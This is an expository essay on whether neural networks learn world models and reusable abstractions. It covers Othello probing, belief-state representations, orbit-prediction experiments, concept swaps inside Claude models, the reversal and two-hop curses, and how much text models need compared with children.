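In the ABA problems, the prompt shows everything the rule depends on, but most data come from processes with hidden parts. A list of chess moves does not show the pieces on the board, and a record of a planet's positions does not show the pull of gravity that moves it. A latent variable is a quantity that helped to produce the data but does not appear in them. Recovering one is a form of abstraction, because many different sequences can lead to the same hidden state.

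Researchers often call a representation of the hidden process a "world model", but they use the term for three separate claims. The first is that a model encodes the state, such as the positions of the pieces on a board. The second is that it encodes the rules by which one state leads to another, and the third is that it uses the state and the rules when it learns something new. A model could track a board through thousands of special cases without encoding a compact version of the rules, or it could encode the rules without using them in a new task. Using the rules matters most for learning efficiency, because that would let a model learn the new task from few examples.

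### Othello from lists of moves

The best-known early experiments used Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A written record lists only the square where each disc was placed, so it doesn't show which colour a disc is ten moves later.

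In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or showing it the board. The move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting on a particular one of the four possible opening squares. Its error rate on games it had never seen was 0.02 per cent.

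They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than on a network with random weights. A more flexible probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at its best layer, against about 26 per cent on the random network. To test whether the network used this information, they altered the activations until the probe's output changed the colour of one disc. They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves and missing legal moves as errors. The edit cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and it worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach.

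Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler code in the same network, which represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single weighted sum can read its colour on every turn. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, while linear probes for colour stayed at about 75 per cent. Adding one vector per layer was enough to change a disc's owner in the network's representation, with an average of 0.10 errors afterwards. Because the probe and the edit are so simple, the probe is unlikely to have computed the board itself.

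Some of that accuracy doesn't require tracking flips, because some discs never change colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the linear probe with a baseline that assumes no disc ever flips. The probe closed 92 per cent of the gap between this baseline and perfect accuracy. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report that seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the layout of the board when trained on the game.

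This is strong evidence that the models encode the state, but the evidence that they encode the law is weaker. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a game by its starting board, a rule for updating the board and a rule for which moves are legal. A network could imitate both rules with a large collection of shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found signs of such shortcuts from about move 30, when the correct set of legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer of their network than the complete board did. This happened more often as the board filled up and each empty square became more likely to be a legal move. A simpler cue may be enough at that stage, such as whether an empty square has the current player's discs around it. Editing the encoded board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, which suggests that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves.

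### Beliefs about a hidden state

In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly. Usually, though, the data leave the hidden state uncertain, and the best a predictor can do is assign a probability to each possible state and update these probabilities with every token. This set of probabilities is called a belief state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers represent belief states.

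Their simplest example is a process that repeats three steps: write 0, write 1, write a random digit. We can name its states Zero, One and Random, after what comes next. This is a hidden Markov model, a process with unseen states and fixed probabilities for which token each state produces and which state follows. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know the current state. If bᵢ is the probability they give to state *i*, then after token *x* their probability for state *j* becomes

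b′ⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢ P(x, j | i) / P(x)

Here P(x, j | i) is the chance that a process in state *i* writes *x* and moves to state *j*. Dividing by the overall chance of *x* makes the new probabilities add up to one. If the first token is 1, the process started in either One or Random. The chance of starting in One and writing 1 is 1/3, and the chance of starting in Random and writing 1 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The process then moves from One to Random or from Random to Zero, so Random is now twice as likely as Zero.

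| Tokens so far | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the token after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

After both "1 0" and "0 1", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the beliefs are very different, and so are the predictions one step later. A predictor that permanently merged the two cases would soon lose accuracy. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens, so it's less obvious that it has to keep the distinction at every position, and Shai and colleagues treat that as a hypothesis to test.

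When a process has three states, a belief about which state it is in consists of three probabilities, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For one process, called Mess3, these points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3's output and fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in the last layer to the three probabilities. The map reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone did not produce the fractal.

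Another process generates two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the state of this process, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The researchers could recover the beliefs only by combining activations from all layers. The last layer no longer distinguished between beliefs that give the same next-token probabilities.

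Shai and colleagues point out that the board in a game such as Othello corresponds to the belief state, so their theory predicts the results of the Othello experiments. The processes they studied had only three to five states and two or three tokens, and they didn't test whether the network uses the beliefs it encodes. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that the hidden process determines everything in these toy languages but would be one influence among many in English. Larger models also form similar representations in context. According to *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), linear probes recovered beliefs from Qwen3.5-9B when its prompt contained only the output of such a process. Probes fitted to one version of a process worked well on similar versions and poorly on dissimilar ones, so the encoding is only partly abstract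 by the transfer test.

### What a model extrapolates from a few examples

Probes and edits examine a model on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead studied what a trained model does with a new task. They call their method an inductive bias probe, although it does not read activations.

One of their cases is a walker on a row of five squares. The tokens are "left", "stay" and "right", and the walker starts on square 1, so "right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2. The researchers first train a network to predict the next token. They then label each square 0 or 1 at random, train the network further on 100 sequences with the label of the square where each one ends, and let it label other sequences. They repeat this with 100 random labellings. A network that relies on the walker's position should give the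 same label to all sequences that end on the same square. Across many labellings, it should also treat different squares differently. Two scores measure this:

respecting the state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

The researchers rescale both so that 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 means perfect. The same procedure works for Othello, with a random label for each board. The networks listed in the table as "without" next-token training started from random weights.

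| Transformer | Respecting the state | Distinguishing states |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, without next-token training | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Walker, with next-token training | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello, without next-token training | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, with next-token training | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The trained transformers almost never predicted an illegal move in either task. But training on Othello did not make the transformer's predictions in new tasks more consistent with the board, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. The network's design also affected the results. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a single running state, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the walker task.

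Vafa and colleagues tested what the Othello models relied on instead by dividing the pairs of different boards into those with the same legal next moves and those with different ones. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the others. All five network designs showed this pattern in both tasks. So the models, to some extent, extend a new label from one board to another that allows the same moves.

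Grouping boards in this way is an abstraction. It maps many boards to one value and keeps exactly what matters for the legality of the next move, but it is the wrong abstraction for other purposes. The walker can move in either direction from squares 2, 3 and 4, so a predictor of the next legal token can treat them alike, but telling whether the walker is in the left half of the row requires separating 2 from 4. Even predicting legal moves two steps ahead requires a finer grouping, because "left, left" is possible from square 3 but not from square 2.

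The networks make legal moves throughout, so they must compute the finer state somewhere. Shai and colleagues' results suggest a possible explanation. The last layer may already have merged states with the same next-token prediction. If learning from 100 examples builds mainly on that layer, the network would give merged states the same label even though its earlier layers keep them apart. Neither study tested this.

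The probe also penalises a learner for treating similar boards alike, which would help in most real tasks. Its labels are random, so two boards that differ by one disc have unrelated labels, and giving them the same label loses points for failing to distinguish them. Boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other in other ways, which could account for part of the gap between 0.46 and 0.63.

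Next-token training helped a great deal with more natural tasks, so some of what the models had learned about the board was reusable. When Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict which colour had more discs on the board, accuracy was 96 per cent with prior training on Othello moves and 75 per cent without it. When the task was to predict which half of the board had more black discs, accuracy was 97 per cent with the prior training and 86 per cent without it. Network designs that scored better on the probe also tended to do better on these tasks, though the correlations (0.46 to 0.97) are rough because they come from only five designs.

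### Orbits without gravity

Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict the planets' positions before anyone knew the underlying law. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them, F = Gm₁m₂/r². The same law also explains falling apples and tides.

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the planets' coordinates, about 20 billion tokens. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Its force predictions for our solar system were poor when it was given 1 per cent of the true forces as examples. In a larger test on thousands of systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of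 numbers, to find the law implied by the network's predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance.

For comparison, Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted each force from the two most similar known cases, and the search then found Newton's law in all five samples. This comparison is somewhat unfair because a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the transformer could not have inferred that mass from the orbit. The researchers partly made up for this by supplying the true force at two points on each test orbit. They also tested pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose orbits do reveal the masses, and again got a nonsensical law, so missing information is not the whole explanation.

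They tried a smaller version on three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the 450 recorded positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining values. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the results were poor, although the models' training text surely contained Newton's law many times. The test covered only five solar systems and didn't name the quantity, so it is weak evidence of what such models can do when asked about gravity directly. But it does show that a model that has read a law won't necessarily use it.

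### Building in smoothness, stability and locality

In a February 2026 reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trace the failure to the design of the orbit model. They added three inductive biases, none of which is specific to gravity.

Their starting point was spatial smoothness. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. At the start of training, tokens for neighbouring intervals are as unrelated as "cat" and "Thursday", and the network has to learn from data which ones are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the finished model had learned this only roughly. The best linear map from its token vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. In simpler experiments with waves, the error followed

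1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of intervals and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of intervals therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network the coordinates as plain numbers.

Plain numbers also made long predictions unstable. As the network extended a path from its own earlier predictions, small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues stabilized the predictions by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct for slightly wrong inputs. With the best settings for each method, plain numbers then gave better predictions than tokens at every training set size.

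These two changes produced Kepler's ellipses, but not Newton's force. The third bias was temporal locality, which limits how far back the network can look. For short time steps, a standard approximation to Newton's law is

rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ + (Δt)² aᵢ

where rᵢ is the planet's position at step *i*, Δt is the time between steps and aᵢ is the acceleration caused by gravity. The first two terms carry the planet on in a straight line at its current speed, and the last one bends the path towards the sun. Two positions are therefore all that the law needs. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for the force and for the dimensions of the ellipse:

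| Positions the network can see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network seems to fit an ellipse to past positions and continue the curve when its context is long, but to compute the force when its context is only two positions. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes another network that recovered a Kepler-type relation between the size of an orbit and how often the planet completes it, using simulated orbits.

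The reply doesn't report how much data the force representation took, so it can't show that locality made Newton's law learnable from little data, but it does give some figures for the other changes. With 100,000 training points, or about 1,000 orbits, the network with tokens still did noticeably worse on new orbits than on the ones it had trained on, while the network with plain numbers showed almost no gap. Comparing this with Vafa and colleagues' 20 billion tokens would be misleading, because the new problem was much easier. It had one planet at a time, one time step and the same gravitational strength in every system, so the force depended only on position and the network didn't have to learn the role of mass.

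Linear probes are also the only evidence that the short-context network found Newton's law. Liu and colleagues did not edit the force inside the network or repeat the inductive bias probe, so we don't know whether the network would use the force when learning a new task. They found that it predicted long stretches of an orbit less accurately than the network that fitted ellipses, which is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction alone would therefore favour the ellipse, and the researchers got the force by withholding information the network could have used. That works for planets because two positions contain everything relevant about the past, but a language model that could see only two tokens would lose most of the information it needs.

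## Whether a concept learned once is reused

An abstraction saves training text only if a model can reuse what it learns in one context in others. Suppose that text refers to France in ten ways, such as "France" and "the country that makes champagne", and that a model has to answer four kinds of question about it (the numbers are invented). If the model learns each pairing of a description and a question separately, it has 40 things to learn. If all ten descriptions lead to one internal state, and the model answers all four kinds of question from that state, it has only 14 (10 + 4). But a model may not reuse what it learns in this way. Vafa and colleagues' orbit model predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly but did poorly when the task changed to predicting forces.

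A trained model can reuse a concept for several purposes within a single prompt. It can also reuse what it learned from one training document when it learns from another or answers questions about it. Reuse across documents matters more for how much training text a model needs, but most of the positive evidence concerns reuse within a prompt.

### One representation of France, several questions

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested reuse by swapping one concept for another inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). To find the concepts, they built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which looks for representations that make a particular word more likely now or later in the text.

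The method starts from a small change to the activation vector at some layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at the same position and later ones. For very small changes, a matrix called the Jacobian describes the effect. In any single prompt, this matrix mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever that prompt happens to call for. The researchers therefore averaged it over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

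J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(this layer)

Multiplying an activation by J and converting the result into token scores in the usual way gives a ranked list of words. Each word also has its own direction at each layer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranks highly in Sonnet's middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

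The researchers could then swap two concepts by measuring how strongly an activation points in each direction and exchanging the two numbers. If the numbers were 5 for France and 1 for China, for example, the new activation would be

h′ = h − 4v(France) + 4v(China)

where v is the direction for each word. The rest of the activation stays the same. Gurnee and colleagues made this swap in prompts asking for France's capital, language and continent, and Sonnet answered with Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, adds a question about currency, for which the answer became the yuan. One edit would hardly have changed all four answers if each question had used its own copy of France.

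The full test had more mixed results. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 192 swaps in total. The expected answer ranked first in 76 swaps, or 40 per cent, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction. Sonnet may handle small numbers somewhere else, or it may represent them in a shared form that the lens misses. The lens also has no direction for a concept that takes more than one token to name. For these reasons, a failed swap isn't good evidence that a concept has several copies.

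Swaps also worked on the steps that the model left unstated in two-step questions. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed its answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect at a depth about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the numbers. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

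### What the model loses without the shared space

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a small number of lens directions can reproduce. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. To find out what depends on it, they removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to output next, to target its internal reasoning.

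With the widest band of layers removed, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance on analogies, summaries, translation and free-response trivia fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment and grammar judgements, and finding answers in a passage barely declined. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when Sonnet wrote out its steps, probably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its activations. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the surviving abilities, which fits the multiple-choice results better than the trivia results.

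Removing the J-space also disturbed most next-token predictions in ordinary text much less than it disturbed answers to two-step questions. If most tokens can be predicted without widely shared concepts, most of the training signal may do little to promote sharing.

Another experiment showed that a model may not use a shared concept for every task that involves it. The researchers gave Sonnet passages in one language, such as Spanish, and swapped its internal concept of "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question that followed. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked Sonnet to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the passage. Sonnet could have picked up the language from the passage's text, which was unchanged,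 but writing in Spanish and answering questions about Spanish evidently relied on different information inside the model.

### Checks by outside researchers

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains assessments of the work by outside experts Anthropic invited to comment, as well as a partial replication. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache see the France experiment as an example of "global availability", in which many processes can use the same piece of information. They also point out that information can enter the J-space when a task requires it. For example, Sonnet tracks a line's length to break it in the right place, but numbers appear in the J-space only when someone asks a question that depends on the length.

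Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues that we should expect such sharing. If many parts of a model produce a concept and many others use it, a consistent direction means that each pair doesn't need its own encoding. He adds that if one part produces a concept and only one other uses it, they may not need the shared direction, so reuse should be most common for widely useful concepts.

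Nanda and two colleagues also tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and he considers the core claims replicated. The tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked. Swaps had a weak effect on which item the model named when asked to think of one. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda says could be due to mistakes in the replication or to the model being less capable. He does not list the France test, which is the most direct evidence for reuse, among the experiments.

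The results for two-step questions were ambiguous. Swapping the final answer in Qwen always worked at least as well as swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, which may be related by simple addition:

v(Paris) ≈ v(France) + v(capital city)

Swapping France for China would then produce Beijing without a separate second step. That would weaken the evidence for two-step reasoning, but the model would still be reusing a concept, since the same "capital city" direction would work for every country. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applied the lens to the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34 when the prompt mentioned an animal that spins webs. This confirms that the concept is present, but confirming that Gemma uses it would require a swap.

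All these experiments used models that had already been trained. They suggest that questions about China's capital and currency start from the same representation. But Sonnet still had to learn both answers from text, and the swaps can't show how many times it had to read each one.

### Facts that work in only one direction

The best-known failure of reuse across training examples is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (*The Reversal Curse*, 2023) trained GPT-3 and Llama models further on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could learn to complete a fact in the order they had seen, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to give the right name than a random one.

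The failure was milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. Text about celebrities usually mentions the celebrity first, so the training data could explain some of this difference. That explanation doesn't apply to the invented facts, because the researchers controlled the order in that text.

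When the prompt contained "A is B", the models could work out "B is A", so they had the concept of identity needed to reverse the sentence. But they failed to apply it to a fact stored in their weights.

Nanda's account of how models recall facts suggests why a model can learn a fact in one direction and fail to recall it in the other. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", its feed-forward blocks use the name as a key to retrieve facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago". This lookup works in one direction. Training on a sentence about Hawthorne teaches the model what to retrieve when it reads his name, but the loss on that sentence doesn't train it to create a second entry under *Abyssal Melodies*. People also find it harder to recall memorised pairs in reverse, so some asymmetry is normal, but a complete failure is more surprising.

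The example of Tom Cruise's mother is no longer much use for testing new models, because writing about the reversal curse has put the reversed fact into much online text. Models that search the web or write out their reasoning can also avoid the problem without storing the fact in a more flexible form.

### Two facts that don't combine

To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", a model must know that John Lennon performed the song and whom he married. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, tested such questions with invented facts, so a model could not have seen the combined answer. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on the facts. When the two facts had appeared only in separate documents, the models did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately. They succeeded if they could write out the intermediate step, or if both facts had appeared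 together in training or were in the prompt.

A later version of the paper reports an exception in which models could combine one invented fact with one well-known fact without writing anything out. Models can therefore combine separately learned facts, but perhaps only when they have learned at least one of the facts thoroughly.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, by Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), offers an explanation based on where a network stores each fact. They trained transformers from scratch on artificial facts and on some of the two-step conclusions that followed from them. After very long training, the networks could draw new conclusions from facts that had appeared in other two-step examples, but they never learned to do so with facts they had seen only in isolation.

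The successful networks found the intermediate answer (the performer, in the Lennon question) in their lower layers and used it to look up the second fact (his spouse) in their upper layers. A fact learned on its own may be stored only in the lower layers, which have already run by the time the network has identified Lennon. The network can use the fact for the second step only if a higher layer also stores it, and ordinary training on the single fact doesn't require that.

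Two further results support this explanation. Generalisation improved when the researchers made different layers share weights, so that a fact stored in one layer was also available in another. The unmodified networks could also compare two people's ages using separately learned facts, because they could look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers. The failure therefore comes partly from the transformer's fixed sequence of layers, and adding more abstract categories wouldn't necessarily solve it.

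More recent models do much better on familiar facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of Gurnee and colleagues' two-step questions correctly before they altered its activations, and Nanda says that leading models can do two or three steps of arithmetic without writing anything out. The swaps are also evidence against simple memorisation, because Sonnet's training text is unlikely to include the claim that an animal that spins webs has six legs. But spiders, their webs and their eight legs often appear in the same document, so success with such questions does not show that a model can combine facts that appear only separately in its training text. It also does not show how often those facts have to appear.

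### Learning what the current task doesn't need

The same contrast runs through these experiments:

| Task | Information in the prompt | Information learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse "A is B" | Succeeds | Fails for invented facts |
| Combine two invented facts without written steps | Succeeds | Chance level if the facts were in separate documents |
| Combine an invented fact with a well-known one | Not the point of the test | Succeeds |

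*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues that such failures all occur because neural networks are poor at learning things that are not useful now but may become useful later. Psychologists call this "latent learning". In classic experiments, rats that had explored a maze without any reward found their way quickly once food was placed in it, so they had learned the layout before they needed it. The paper's explanation for the weakness in neural networks is that training stores what the current task requires in a form suited to that task. When a language model reads "A is B", the task is to predict B.

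The researchers found similar failures in tasks ranging from reversed statements to simulated navigation. As part of the solution, they propose a form of episodic memory, which stores past experiences and retrieves relevant ones when the system faces a new task. In their experiments, networks generalised better on many of the tasks when their input included past examples. Retrieval lets a model reuse information from its prompt, which models do much better than reusing what they learned in training. Dehaene and Naccache also list the lack of a lasting episodic memory among the differences between Claude and people.

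These experiments used an "oracle" that always retrieved useful examples, so they show what retrieval could achieve but not how to build it. The networks also learned to use the retrieved examples only if their training included examples in which one part of the input helped with another. Still, the account suggests that a model may need so much text even if it has the abstract concepts to reverse a sentence or combine two facts, because it applies them only to its current input.

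### Fractured and unified representations

Training may often fail to produce a single concept at all. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that standard training tends to produce fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if a network has several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one concept, such as separate ways of counting apples and bricks. It is entangled if things that should be independent interfere with each other, as when the kind of object affects the count. The ideal is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each regularity and keeps unrelated regularities separate.

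If fracture is common, networks could need much more data. A network that improved its arithmetic while learning calculus would not get better at arithmetic in physics and would have to learn the same improvement twice.

The main evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Kumar and colleagues started with a network that draws a nearly symmetrical skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the parents of each new generation. They then took a second network of the same design, with random weights, and trained it in the standard way to copy the skull. The two pictures look identical. However, the Picbreeder network represents symmetry in its early layers and uses that representation for both sides of the face, while the trained network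 has no symmetrical representation until its output layer.

Changing certain single weights in the Picbreeder network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, while leaving most of the face intact. In the trained copy, changing any single weight only distorted the picture. The researchers found similar results for two other images, with a more standard network design, and when they changed the weights in random directions. They think the order of learning matters, because the skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull.

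Reproducing one image of a skull is very different from modelling language. A network can reproduce a single image by memorising its two halves separately, whereas a language model is trained on the same regularities in millions of contexts. The comparison also favours Picbreeder, because its own network had produced the target image and people had chosen that image's ancestors partly for their appearance. Kumar and colleagues call the skull an imperfect analogy and accept that training on enough different skulls might produce a unified representation.

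Their examples from language models are suggestive but weak evidence. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but in all three trials it answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 does not make this mistake. GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but failed to do the same with the words of a sentence. That failure may have another cause, because replacing only the specified words would often make the sentence ungrammatical. Evidence from inside language models is also mixed. Many circuits work across several languages, and one edit to "France" can change several answers, but an edit to "Spanish" affects only some uses of the language.

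Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the difference affects later learning. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old knowledge when a network trains on new data. In their simplest experiment, they built a network by hand to compute

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

A single weight in this network can change the slope on both sides of zero. The researchers trained the network on positive numbers only, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 and then raising it back to 1. After 20 cycles, they measured its error on negative numbers and found that it had forgotten much less than networks that had learned the same function through standard training. The Picbreeder networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple also forgot less than trained copies when the researchers repeatedly altered part of the picture and changed it back.

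Several controls suggest that the network's organisation was responsible. Adding spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks made them forget more. In one butterfly task, rewarding a standard network for representing symmetry during its initial training reduced forgetting by 47 per cent, while rewarding the wrong symmetry increased it.

The advantage depended on the new data fitting the existing representation. The hand-built network forgot more if the slope changed too abruptly, and it did worse than the standard networks when the new target was a sawtooth pattern. The Picbreeder network also forgot a great deal when the researchers painted an X on one side of the skull. Because the two sides share a representation, a change to one carries over to the other even when it shouldn't.

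The experiments measured how much the networks forgot after returning to the original task, not how many examples they needed to learn something new. Lehman and Stanley did not test language models, and they do not yet have a general way to find the regularities a network should unify. In preliminary experiments, even further training to add another bend to the hand-built function disrupted the function's unified representation.

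## How much text people and models need

Sample efficiency means how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People use the term in three ways. The first compares how much data an untrained model and a child need to learn a language. The second concerns how many times a trained model must be trained on a new fact or skill before its weights retain it. The third concerns in-context learning. A learner can be efficient in one of these ways and very inefficient in another. Llama 3.1 worked out the ABA rule from two examples, but only after Meta had trained it on about 15 trillion tokens.

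### A lifetime of words

Nobody has recorded everything a person hears and reads from birth to adulthood, so estimates rely on samples. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) puts speech around a child at up to about a million words a month, and at about 100,000 in homes where children hear little language. By the age of 20, the higher rate gives roughly 200 million words and the lower rate roughly 30 million. Someone who also reads two or three books a week for 10 to 15 years could reach 400 million. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour, which gives about 210 million words over 18 years at 16 waking hours a day.

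The figures for models are less certain because many companies keep the size of their training sets secret. Patel estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The table uses 10 and 100 trillion.

| Estimate of a person's language input | Words | Ratio for 10 trillion tokens | Ratio for 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, little speech and no reading | 30 million | 330,000 | 3.3 million |
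| Patel | 200 million | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Frank, much speech and much reading | 400 million | 25,000 | 250,000 |

A token is usually a little shorter than a word, so these ratios are slightly too high, but the difference hardly matters at this scale. Patel puts the gap at close to a million-fold, which is at the high end of what his numbers support. Korchinski and colleagues' factor of more than 100,000 falls near the middle of the table.

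The gap has grown because developers train models on more text. Frank compared people with GPT-3, which trained on 500 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model that trained on about a trillion. GPT-3's training text was 2,500 times as long as Patel's estimate for a person.

However, these ratios compare how much text the learners received, while sample efficiency is about how much they need. A frontier model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law, medicine and chemistry, which no single person can do. If much of its training text was needed for knowledge that most people never acquire, a model might match an ordinary adult with far less text. Frank adds that researchers tend to give models complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of help. He still expects a gap under matched conditions, because adults pass most of the tests used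 on models after encountering much less language.

The most direct way to measure need is to train a model on a human amount of text and see what it can do.

### Grammar from a child's share of text

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM challenge to train language models on limited amounts of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes its two standard tracks. One allows less than 10 million words of training text, and the other allows less than 100 million. At Frank's higher rate, a child hears 100 million words in a little over eight years. The fourth round adds a track for models that learn from English, Dutch and Chinese.

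The organisers' 2023 report on the first round says that the winning entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. This result applies only to the challenge's own tests. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the main tracks as a competition on particular tests of syntax, where a small model has the best chance. In the second round, entries that used more computing power generally scored higher, so they partly made up for having less text by processing it more intensively.

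Models seem to need much less text to learn grammar than to acquire knowledge. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2021), Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues trained versions of the same model on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with one trained on about 30 billion. The models learned most of the tested grammatical features from 10 to 100 million words, but their common-sense knowledge and performance on practical language tasks kept improving well beyond that. If this holds generally, the gap between people and models in the text needed to learn grammar may be quite small, and most of the trillions of training tokens are used to learn other things.

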